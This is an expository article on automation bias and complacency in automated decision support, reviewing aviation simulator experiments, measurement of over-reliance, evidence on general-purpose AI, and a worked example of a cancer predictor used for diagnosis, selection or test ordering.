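# Over-trust, complacency and unchecked errors in automated decision support

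## Decision support, degrees of automation and why people stop checking

A decision support system is software that gives a person information, a score or a recommendation for a decision that formally remains theirs. Examples include a prescribing program that warns a doctor of a harmful interaction between two drugs and a satellite navigation unit that proposes a route to a driver. The person is supposed to check the output before acting on it, to catch the software's errors.

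Research on people's failure to catch errors in automated decision support began in aviation and later spread to medicine, the military and public administration. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies from several fields, with a focus on healthcare. They noted that most research finds better overall performance when clinicians use decision support, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors the systems introduce. A system can therefore improve the average decision and still cause particular mistakes that the same person would not have made alone. They concluded that the effect appears "fairly robust and generic" across research fields, and *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* quotes this conclusion in a discussion of automated government decisions.

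### Stages and degrees of automation

The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does. The widely cited scale is Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, published in 1978. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reprints the scale in order to criticise it. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it. At level 10 the computer acts alone and ignores the human. Decision support usually means roughly levels 2 to 5, where nothing happens unless a person chooses it.

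A single number for the degree of automation doesn't show which parts of a task the machine has taken over. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each stage can be automated to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. Hospital software might collect a patient's test results from several databases (acquisition), combine them into a risk score (analysis), recommend a scan (selection) and book the appointment (action). Another hospital might buy only the score and leave the rest to its doctors. A doctor signs the decision in both hospitals, but the doctor in the first gets involved at a much later stage and sees less of the raw data.

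Parasuraman and colleagues argued that designers should judge a degree of automation primarily by its effects on human performance. They placed the machine's reliability and the harm that could follow from its outputs among the secondary criteria. They started from the premise that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it, so the accuracy of a decision depends on more than the accuracy of the software.

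Many systems stop at analysis and produce a score. Someone must then choose a threshold, the score at which the system flags a case or prompts the user. A false positive is a flagged case without the condition, and a false negative is an unflagged case with it. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives and fewer false negatives. The consequences of an error also depend on how the flag is used. Clinicians could use the same cancer predictor to decide whom to test first or to say who has cancer. A false negative might delay a test in the first use and end the search for a tumour in the second.

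### Excessive automation and excessive human control

Shneiderman objects that the ten levels put human control and automation at opposite ends of one line, so that a designer who wants more of one must accept less of the other. The six levels that the US Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving cars do the same. Shneiderman instead puts human control and automation on separate axes. A modern camera is high on both, since it automates a good deal while the photographer still decides what to photograph. An airbag has high automation and almost no human control, which is right for a device that must act faster than a person can. Piano playing has high human control and little automation, because the point is to do it oneself.

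The framework also marks a danger region at each extreme. Shneiderman's main example of excessive automation is MCAS, the automatic flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. It depended on a single sensor for the aircraft's angle to the airflow. The designers believed the software could not fail, so they left it out of the user manual, and pilots had no training in overriding it. His other example is a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. The name "Autopilot" suggested more capability than the car had, and the design let drivers ignore warnings that they should watch the road.

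Excessive human control also harms people. Shneiderman points to ignition locks that stop a drunk driver from starting a car, and to train controls that prevent an engineer from taking a curve too fast. Both devices save lives by taking a choice away from a person, so returning work to the human is not always safer.

The framework uses cases to argue about design and does not measure where the danger region begins. As a working definition, automation becomes excessive at the point where errors pass because the person no longer checks, or no longer can. The Tesla driver could have watched the road, but greater vigilance would have helped the 737 MAX pilots little, because their manual did not mention that the software existed.

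### Trust, reliance and attention

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave the field an early vocabulary. They used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation, "disuse" for the neglect of useful automation, and "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Later writers have used these and related terms loosely, and several need to be distinguished.

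Over-trust is the belief that a system is more reliable than it is, while over-reliance is the behaviour of accepting a system's output when it is wrong. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. For example, a junior doctor may think poorly of a prescribing program and still accept its bad suggestion, because overriding it means writing a justification at the end of a long shift. Under-reliance is rejecting a system's output when it is right.

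Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes call for. A person who checks a very reliable and harmless system once a week may not be complacent. Automation bias is letting a system's advice take the place of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

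The same definition covers two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when a driver follows a navigation unit's directions into a closed road despite a sign marking the closure. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, someone might send a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spell checker did not underline it. Omission errors are usually harder to notice because there is no advice on the screen to disagree with.

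*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) observes that researchers have mostly treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects, and proposes that attention helps explain both. According to the review, complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, a pattern that goes back to flight-simulator experiments. On this account, complacent operators are often busy and check whatever seems most likely to need attention.

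Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse, or under-reliance on automation, to false alarms, and the false alarms to designers who set a threshold without considering how rare the condition is. Suppose an alarm detects 95% of real faults in a machine and also sounds in 2% of inspections where there is no fault. If 10 inspections in 10,000 involve a real fault, the alarm will sound correctly about 10 times and falsely about 200 times. With some twenty false alarms for each true one, it is reasonable for an operator to learn to ignore the alarm, but that operator will eventually ignore a real fault.

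### When a check pays

Checking costs time and attention, and most checks of a good system find nothing. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, and L the loss if a wrong output gets through. Someone who accepts outputs unchecked can expect to lose p × L per case. Now let c be the cost of a check and d the chance that a check catches an error that is there. With checking, the expected loss from errors falls to p × (1 − d) × L, but the person has also spent c. The check pays when what it saves exceeds what it costs:

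p × d × L > c

Suppose an uncaught error costs £1,000, a check catches 80% of errors, and each check costs £7 of somebody's time. A check is worth making if the tool is wrong in 1% of cases, because it saves £8 on average, but not if the tool is wrong in 0.8% of cases, because the saving falls to £6.40.

Improving a tool can therefore increase the number of uncaught errors if it leads users to stop checking. Suppose users check half the outputs of the tool that is wrong in 1.0% of cases, and catch 80% of the errors in that half. In 10,000 cases, they catch 40 of the 100 errors and miss 60. The developer then releases a version that is wrong in only 0.8% of cases, and the users stop checking, so all 80 errors remain in the final decisions. The tool's error rate has fallen by a fifth, but the number of uncaught errors has risen by a third. More generally, if users check a share k of the outputs,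 the rate of uncaught errors is p × (1 − k × d), where p is the tool's error rate and d is the share of errors users catch in the outputs they check. A developer who reports only p leaves out the effect of checking.

At the prices above, dropping the check is sensible if the same person bears the costs of both checking and errors. The old arrangement came to £9.50 per case (£6 in errors and £3.50 in checking), and the new one comes to £8. The calculation changes when the loss is larger or falls on someone else. If an uncaught error costs a patient the equivalent of £5,000, checking every output of the better tool costs £15 per case in errors and effort together, against £40 with no checks. But the clinician bears the £7 cost of each check and the patient bears the £5,000 loss, so a clinician under time pressure may well skip the check.

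Over-trust arises because users have to estimate p from experience. If a tool is wrong in 0.8% of cases, a user who checks every output and catches 80% of the errors has a better than even chance of finding none in the first hundred cases. A user who does not check finds no errors unless their consequences come to light later. Users who stop checking therefore lose most of the evidence that would give them a reason to start again. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a similar pattern in clinicians, who are least likely to catch errors when a system has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift.

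The value of d depends on what else the person can see. A doctor with the original test results can compare them with the recommendation. If the software also selected which results to display, the screen may show no sign of an error in that selection, and d for that error is close to zero. This is the form of excessive automation in which people can no longer check, and urging them to be careful does not help. Goddard and colleagues list giving the user information instead of a recommendation among the measures that may reduce automation bias. They also list workload, task complexity and time pressure as conditions that worsen it, all of which raise c.

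Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, compared prescribing with and without medication alerts and recorded how far participants verified that a prescription was safe, for example by consulting a drug reference. Participants verified less when they had the alerts. When the decision support was wrong, less verification was associated with more prescribing errors. People who skip checks may differ in other ways from people who make them, but the association is what one would expect if verification caught some of the system's mistakes.

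The formula describes when a check is worth making, but few people at work decide by multiplying probabilities. Whether they check depends in large part on habit, which employers shape. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's AEGIS combat system and concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways, depending on their procedures, doctrine and training. An employer that allots two minutes per case in effect sets c for everyone who works there.

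### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is the share of a system's wrong outputs that users accept, and under-reliance is the share of its correct outputs that they reject. Measuring either rate requires knowing the correct answers, which is why researchers often plant errors in the advice and observe how participants respond. A hospital can calculate an override rate from its own logs, but this doesn't show whether users overrode the right outputs. Users who override 5% of outputs may have caught every error, or they may have rejected good advice and accepted all of the bad.

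A measurement also needs a baseline, since a person who accepts a wrong output might have made the same mistake unaided. Researchers can have participants do comparable cases without the system, as Lyell and colleagues did, and compare the error rates. They can also ask for an answer before the advice appears and count how often participants switch from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. This shows the influence of the advice directly, but it also alters the task, because participants who have already answered have done the thinking that automation bias would have led them to skip.

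A study that counts only over-reliance can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose that a system gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 90 of them. These are three invented users:

| User | Wrong advice accepted (of 10) | Right advice rejected (of 90) | Correct final answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Distrusts the system | 2 | 30 | 68 |
| Checks doubtful cases | 5 | 3 | 92 |

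The distrustful user has the lowest over-reliance of the three, accepting two errors out of ten, but gets 22 more cases wrong than the user who accepts everything. A training course or warning label that made people suspicious of all advice would also score well on over-reliance while doing damage in practice. Only the user who checks the doubtful cases does better than the system would have done alone, and this is visible only when both columns of errors are considered.

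Researchers who plant errors in a system's advice make it wrong far more often than a marketable product would be. If a tool were wrong in only 0.8% of cases, a participant would have to work through 1,250 cases to see ten errors, and few researchers can ask for that many. Participants who notice the high error rate may check more than they would at work, and the experiment would then understate over-reliance. But participants also know that no patient will suffer, which may make them check less. The size of an effect in the laboratory is therefore a poor guide to its size in a clinic, even when its direction is clear.

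### The evidence on general-purpose AI

Much of this research predates chatbots. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the newer evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research on general-purpose AI (systems that can perform many kinds of tasks) with contributions from more than 100 experts. They treat automation bias as a risk to human autonomy and find evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. They also judge that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has grown since the previous edition in January 2025.

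Their main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material using suggestions labelled as AI-generated. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and when they had more favourable attitudes toward AI. The effort result matches a rise in c. The attitude result fits a low estimate of p, but it is weaker evidence about causes because researchers cannot assign attitudes at random.

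Bengio and colleagues also cite a clinical study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. If that result holds up, using AI can reduce the skill people need to catch its errors. They call for further studies before anyone relies on such findings.

It is less settled whether chatbots make automation bias worse than older software did. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than an output deserves, but none of the studies it reviewed tested this directly.

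Bengio and colleagues mostly report proposed remedies rather than results. Employers could make people more accountable for their decisions, so that the person doing the checking bears some of L. They could also run "reliance drills", which periodically test whether staff over-rely on an AI system. Designers could prompt users to think slowly before they settle on the first suggestion. But people often hand work to an AI system because it is convenient, so a measure that forces them to do the work themselves removes part of the benefit. Researchers have little access to data on how people use these systems outside experiments, and few studies follow the same users over long periods.

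## Flight-simulator experiments on monitoring and automated advice

Psychologists first measured complacency and automation bias in simplified flight simulators during the 1990s. The worry behind the experiments was older and came largely from industrial control rooms. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, where computers ran normal operation and a human operator stood by to take over. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a plant because they think the operator is unreliable, and then leave the operator the tasks they do not know how to automate. The operator also has to watch the automatic system for faults.

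### Why people monitor badly

Bainbridge's first reason came from laboratory studies of vigilance, which showed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens on the display. Faults in a good automatic system are rare, so she concluded that an alarm has to monitor for them, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm breaks. Plant managers traditionally made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

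Bainbridge also doubted that an attentive operator could check a computer's decisions, calling this "an impossible task". The computer works faster, takes in more variables and applies more exact criteria, so the operator can't follow its calculations as they happen and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what the operator should judge by.

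Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank springs a slow leak, for example, the controller might open the inlet valve a little further each hour. The level stays on target until the valve is fully open, and then it drops. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

An operator who does notice a fault must then deal with it, and months of watching are poor practice for that. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over suddenly has had no chance to do this, and something has already gone wrong, so running the plant takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

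Her paper argues from other people's studies. In one of them, an experiment by Ephrath (1980), a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

### Constant and varying reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) presented its results as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. Forty people took part in two experiments on a PC-based flight simulation. In the main experiment, they tracked a target with a joystick and managed the aircraft's fuel while software monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions.

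*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment, with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block, and each shifted the pointer on one of four meters. When the software detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the software corrected it within four seconds. When the software missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the shifted pointer and press a key. A participant who relied on the light would therefore make an omission error.

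For one group, the software's reliability stayed constant. It detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half of these participants, and 9 of the 16 for the rest. For the other group, reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Average reliability was the same in both groups.

In the first block, both groups detected similar shares of the malfunctions that the automation missed. After the fourth block, participants whose automation varied in reliability were catching more than 80%, while the rate stayed low for those whose automation had constant reliability. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, gives average detection rates of 82% for the variable-reliability group and 33% for the constant-reliability group. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the automated monitoring, leaving participants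 to detect every malfunction. The constant-reliability group improved but still detected fewer malfunctions than the other group.

The researchers found no significant difference in complacency between participants whose software caught 14 of 16 faults and those whose software caught 9. This surprised them, since more reliable software might be expected to make people more complacent. They suggested that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it and keep that view as long as the device behaves the same way. However, the experiment had only 24 participants across all conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability.

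The other 1993 experiment removed the joystick and fuel tasks. With only monitoring to do, participants detected failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether reliability varied. Evidently, participants could see the faults but missed them when other tasks competed for their attention.

This is slightly at odds with Bainbridge's claim that people cannot monitor for rare faults even when they have nothing else to do. But in the 1992 account a malfunction occurred about every 37 seconds, which is frequent by the standards of vigilance research. An airline pilot may go months without a comparable failure. The experiments therefore show that competing tasks are enough to cause poor monitoring, but they do not show how well an undistracted person would do over a long and uneventful watch.

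### Wrong advice in the cockpit

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied aids that also tell the user what to do. For *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), they had pilots of aircraft with computerised displays fly simulated routes that included automation failures. Some failures could lead to omission errors and others to commission errors.

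The best-known event was a false warning of an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the pilots had been reminded of five other indicators of a fire, yet nearly all of them shut down the engine. Some of this may have been prudence, since an unnecessary shutdown usually does less harm than an ignored engine fire. Prudence would be a better explanation if the pilots had checked the other indicators first. But when Mosier and colleagues asked pilots to describe their decisions, the pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared, so their accounts are poor evidence of whether they checked.

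Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that compared people working with and without an automated aid. It appears to be the experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students tracked a target, watched four gauges and pressed buttons as their aircraft passed points on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

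Each participant faced 100 events. The aid gave the right direction on 88, no direction on six and a wrong direction on six. The table shows the average number of correct responses.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid gives the right direction (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gives no direction (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gives a wrong direction (6) | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

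The figure of "about 6" comes from subtraction using Skitka's totals; she did not report it herself. When the aid gave no direction, she counted any response as correct because it showed that the participant had noticed something. This lenient scoring may partly explain why the unaided students did so well on those six events.

Participants with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, against 3% for participants without it. They also followed 65% of its wrong directions. Only one of the 39 participants in this analysis followed none of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all of them. (The report's discussion section credits the aided group with 65% accuracy on the unannounced events, but an average of 2.44 misses out of six gives 59%.)

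The aid still raised the overall score by five points. It led to about 11 more correct responses on the events where it was right and about six fewer on the events where it was wrong or silent. The score counts all errors equally. If errors made when the aid was wrong or silent each did more than about 1.8 times the damage of an ordinary error, the aid would have done more harm than good.

The human check added very little. Someone who did exactly what the aid directed, and nothing else, would have got 88 events right, and the participants averaged 88.7. They responded correctly to between five and six of the aid's 12 failures but got five of the 88 events wrong on which the aid had been right.

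Skitka's participants underestimated the aid. They guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they also underestimated how often its directions were right. On average, then, they relied on the aid too much without trusting it too much. Participants who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. But they answered that question after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

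### Partners, warnings and accountability

Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six opportunities for each, and having a partner made no significant difference to either number.

Psychologists have often found that people put in less effort when they share responsibility, which may be what happened here. But Skitka also gave each co-pilot 75 multiplication problems, to imitate the other duties of the job. A partner with nothing to do except check the aid might have caught more errors. Her result applies to the more usual case, where the second person is busy too.

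The same experiment tested simpler remedies. Showing half the participants the word "Verify" next to every direction from the aid had no effect. Telling participants that they must verify each direction, rather than that they could, also had no effect. A third version of the training explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Participants who received it averaged 2.59 commission errors, about a third fewer than the 3.84 in the group with ordinary training, but they made no fewer omission errors.

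Parasuraman and Manzey later concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's figures are compatible with that, since even the best-trained group followed 43% of the wrong directions, but a reduction of a third would still be useful in a cockpit. The training reduced only commission errors, which makes sense because a wrong direction appears on the screen and can remind a person of the lesson, while an unannounced event gives no such cue.

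Results on accountability are mixed. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots formally accountable for their performance, with no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But Mosier and colleagues found this pattern only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots might both feel accountable and check more. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Perhaps professional pilots already feel responsible for an aircraft, so an experimenter's instructions add little.

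### Limited attention or rational sampling

The attention account in Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review covers both the missed gauges and the false engine fire. How much attention people withdraw from an automated task depends on the system's reliability and consistency, their workload, and their attitude to automation. Attention also declines with each uneventful hour until a noticeable failure occurs.

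On this account, inattention during monitoring leads to omission errors, and inattention while weighing advice leads to commission errors. People can look at information without attending to it. Parasuraman and Manzey point to experiments in which people opened information that contradicted the aid and followed the aid anyway, much as a driver can look straight at a cyclist and fail to see them. Counting glances or mouse clicks would therefore underestimate inattention.

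The 1993 result in which monitoring was the only task supports the account well. Skitka's tracking result fits it less well. If the aid had freed attention for other work, her aided participants should have tracked the target better than the unaided group, but she found no significant difference. The two groups also rated the experiment as equally difficult. The aided participants may simply have been less attentive overall.

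Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, argued that missed failures do not by themselves show complacency. Someone monitoring several displays ought to check each one as often as its failure rate and the stakes justify, so a very reliable display needs only an occasional look. Even a person who follows the best possible schedule will miss a fault that appears and disappears between checks. To demonstrate complacency, researchers would have to work out the best rate of checking and show that people checked less often than that.

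The objection is a serious one for the experiment with four meters. A malfunction stayed visible for ten seconds, so a participant who glanced at the meters every 30 seconds would catch one in three, about the rate Parasuraman and Manzey report for constant reliability. Catching all of them would take a glance every ten seconds, and each glance interrupts the tracking and fuel tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues had told participants to focus on those two tasks, but also to supervise the automation. Whether a glance every 30 seconds is often enough depends on how much a missed malfunction matters compared with a drifting target, and a laboratory game provides no natural way to weigh the two.

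Rational sampling does not explain all of the data, however. Participants whose software missed seven malfunctions in every block had far more reason to check than those whose software missed two, yet the two groups' detection rates did not differ significantly. The constant-reliability group also failed to catch up after the automation stopped working altogether. Both results look more like habit than a well-judged schedule, although the subgroups were small.

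The objection is also weaker for commission errors. A person who misses an unannounced fault may have had no reason to look at that moment, but when an aid indicates that a particular gauge is in the red, the person knows when and where to look and can check with a glance. The checking formula in the previous section implies that never checking can still be worthwhile if errors are rare enough and do little enough harm, but it is hard to see how that would justify shutting down an engine without checking.

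In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) came closer to the standard that Moray and Inagaki asked for, because they measured complacency by skipped checks rather than by missed failures. They gave 24 people an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant, and recorded how much of the information needed to verify each diagnosis the participants looked up. Participants verified too little, and those who checked least were more likely to follow a false diagnosis. Participants who had experienced some of the aid's failures during training checked more.

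### Routine performance and performance after a failure

Each of these experiments tested what happened when one form of automation failed. Designers also need to know how the result changes as the machine takes over more of the task. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation*, combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They rated the degree as higher when automation reached a later stage of the task or did more of the work within a stage.

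As the degree of automation rose, routine performance clearly improved. Workload also fell, but less consistently. When the automation failed, performance was worse at higher degrees of automation, and people understood the situation less well. Researchers sometimes call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

The harm did not seem to build up evenly, and Onnasch and colleagues found it most likely to appear when automation crossed from analysing information to selecting an action. An operator who is told "pressure falling in tank 2" has to give the tank some thought to work out a response, but can follow the recommendation "open valve 4" without thinking about the tank at all. This gives some support to the advice, which Goddard and colleagues also list, to show users information instead of a recommendation.

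The boundary is a pattern across a small number of experiments, and Onnasch and colleagues summarised the effects by statistical significance, which shows their direction more reliably than their size. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a study of licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator, which did not find the trade-off expected from this pattern. The effect may be weaker in real control rooms than in the laboratory, because professional operators have procedures, colleagues and years of training that a student at a PC lacks.

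The newer evidence that Bengio and colleagues reviewed in 2026 supports some of the earlier conclusions. For example, clinicians became worse at detecting tumours unaided, much as Bainbridge would have predicted. But neither the tumour-detection study nor the annotation experiment compared systems that analyse with systems that recommend, so they do not confirm the boundary Onnasch and colleagues proposed between the two.

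## A cancer predictor used to decide whom to test first

Whether a system analyses information or selects an action depends partly on how people use its output. Suppose a model uses medical records and blood tests to estimate each patient's chance of having cancer. A hospital could use these estimates to diagnose cancer, to choose which patients get a definitive test, or only to set the order in which it tests everyone. The model makes the same errors in each case, but they cause different kinds and amounts of harm.

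Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hazard Management*, list "inappropriate degree of automation" among 24 root causes of AI risk. They say that highly automated applications may behave unexpectedly and be less reliable and less safe. They class the hazard as procedural, meaning it arises from people's decisions during development and is hard to quantify. They also assign it to the whole application, including the setting where people use the software, so the developer needs domain experts to deal with it. For procedural hazards, they suggest that the people responsible write down their reasons and that a second person review them.

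Their case study is a neural network that looks for a kind of electrical fault that can start wildfires. They call it decision support because it alerts a person, who decides what to do. They work through four other hazards for this system but not its degree of automation, so they identify that problem without showing what a better choice would look like. They also give no cancer example, and the clinic described below is invented.

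A closer example is a case study in *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) of software that helps pathologists detect tumours in microscope images of tissue. During trials, several clinicians relied too much on its results, even when other evidence contradicted them. The project team responded with a rigorous training programme but did not change how the software was used. Training was only a partial remedy in Skitka's experiment, so using the same model differently might achieve more.

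Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, argue that automating well takes more than predicting well, and that discussions of AI have wrongly equated the two. A hospital with an accurate cancer predictor, for example, must still decide which cases to give to it. A good decision depends on how likely the predictor and the doctor each are to get a particular case wrong.

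### The same errors in three uses

Suppose 10,000 patients have symptoms that might indicate cancer, and 100 of them have it. The model has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 80 of the 100 patients with cancer. Its specificity is 90%, so it does not flag 8,910 of the 9,900 patients without cancer. There is also a definitive test, which we assume for now is never wrong.

The model flags 1,070 patients, 80 with cancer and 990 without. Only 7.5% of the flagged patients have cancer, because the disease is rare among the patients as a whole. The 8,930 unflagged patients include 20 with cancer, or about one in 450. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because the model classifies 89.9% of patients correctly, while classifying everyone as healthy would be correct for 99%.

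If the hospital treats the flag as a diagnosis, it tells 990 people without cancer that they have it and 20 people with cancer that they are healthy. Doctors would rarely start surgery or chemotherapy without a biopsy, which would probably catch most of the 990 errors. The other 20 people have no such protection, because a negative diagnosis gives nobody a reason to do another test.

If the hospital uses the flag to select patients, it tests the 1,070 who are flagged and clears the 990 who don't have cancer. The 20 unflagged patients with cancer are tested only if their doctors send them. Suppose the doctors would have sent 10 of them without the model, perhaps because of something they noticed during an examination. If the low scores lead them to send only five, 15 cancers stay missed instead of 10. The extra five are omission errors that the doctors would not have made without the software.

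Using the model to select patients may still be the better policy overall. If doctors without the model would also have tested half of the 80 flagged patients with cancer, they would have found 50 cancers, compared with 85 with the model. The net gain is 35 because doctors using the model find 40 cancers they would otherwise have missed, but miss five they would have found.

The hospital could instead test all 10,000 patients and use the flag only to decide who goes first. At 200 tests a week, this takes 50 weeks, and patients tested in random order wait 25 weeks on average. If flagged patients go first, they wait 2.7 weeks on average, and unflagged patients wait 27.7 weeks. The average wait for the 100 patients with cancer falls from 25 weeks to 7.7. The hospital still finds the 20 cancers that the model missed, but on average 2.7 weeks later than in random order.

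| Use | 990 flagged, no cancer | 20 unflagged, with cancer | Definitive tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Told they have cancer | All told they are healthy | None |
| Selection | Cleared by the test | 5 found, 15 missed | 1,070, plus doctors' own referrals |
| Ordering | Cleared after 2.7 weeks on average | All found, after 27.7 weeks on average | 10,000 |

Testing flagged patients first leaves the average wait for all 10,000 patients at 25 weeks. Because the flagged group is small, each flagged patient's wait falls by about 22 weeks, while each unflagged patient's wait grows by less than three.

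*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) provides a notation for comparing the uses, P(H | F, A), which is the probability of harm H given a failure F and a degree of automation A. Here a failure is a cancer that the model does not flag, and harm means that the cancer stays undiagnosed. The model's failure rate is 20% in every use, but the probability of harm after a failure is 100% for the verdict, 75% for selection and zero for ordering. If harm instead means waiting more than 26 weeks for a test, the probability for ordering is 54%, compared with 48% if patients are tested in random order. For a fast-growing cancer, a delay that long could be as bad as a miss.

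Diagnostic accuracy studies cannot distinguish between these uses, because sensitivity and specificity are the same in all of them. Public Health Wales' *A rapid review exploring the effectiveness of artificial intelligence for cancer diagnosis* (2026) examined in depth 28 studies of breast, lung and prostate cancer, all of them diagnostic accuracy studies. Most favoured the AI models, although the improvements were not always statistically significant. Such studies can supply the 80% and 90% in the example, but a hospital also needs to know how its doctors treat patients with low scores.

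Using the predictor to order patients for testing can be more automated than using it to give verdicts. Booking software could rank 10,000 patients and send out their appointments with no human involvement, while a doctor signs every verdict. The booking software would score higher on Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation, yet it would leave fewer cancers undiagnosed because everyone still gets the test. Schnitzer and colleagues' description of the hazard leaves this out. It associates the risk with a high degree of automation, but whether a later step can correct the error matters more.

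The best threshold also depends on whether the hospital uses the model to select people for testing or to order them. Suppose a lower threshold raises sensitivity to 95% and reduces specificity to 70%. The model now misses only five cancers, but it flags 3,065 people. For selection, this flags 15 more cancers but requires 1,995 more tests, which a hospital might well accept. For ordering, the change is slightly harmful, because the priority group becomes so large that the average wait for patients with cancer rises from 7.7 weeks to 8.9. The hospital can also order tests without a threshold by working down from the highest score.

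### An independent test

Using a model to choose which patients to test, and in what order, is safer than using it to diagnose them only if the test that follows can correct the model. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* uses the word "critic" for something that validates or approves a system's automated decisions, such as a second safety instrument. In the cancer clinic, the definitive test acts as the critic, provided that its result does not depend on the model's score.

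A blood test run by a machine would usually meet that condition, but many definitive tests are scans or tissue samples that a person interprets. Suppose a radiologist finds 95% of cancers when reading scans without the score, but only 80% after seeing that the model rated the patient as low risk. Of the 20 cancers that the model missed, the radiologist would find 16 instead of 19. Hiding the score until the radiologist has recorded a finding would avoid this, but would also withhold information that is sometimes useful.

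Assuming a perfect test also makes ordering look better than it is. If the definitive test has a specificity of 98%, testing all 10,000 patients produces 198 false diagnoses, about twice the number of real cancers, while testing only the flagged patients produces about 20. The choice between selection and ordering therefore depends on whether 15 missed cancers are worse than about 180 extra false diagnoses and almost 9,000 extra tests.

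### A route for unflagged patients

Random order is a weak baseline for judging the model, because doctors already mark some patients as urgent. If the model's ranking replaced their judgement, a patient whose doctor was worried could drop from the front of the queue to the back. A safer rule is to let either the model or the doctor move a patient forward, but not back.

Suppose the doctors add 500 unflagged patients to the priority group, including 10 of the 20 with cancer. The average wait in the priority group rises from 2.7 weeks to 3.9, but the average wait for all patients with cancer falls from 7.7 weeks to 6.4. The rule works in this example because the doctors have information that the model doesn't have. If they chose the 500 at random, they would include only one patient with cancer, and the average wait for patients with cancer would rise.

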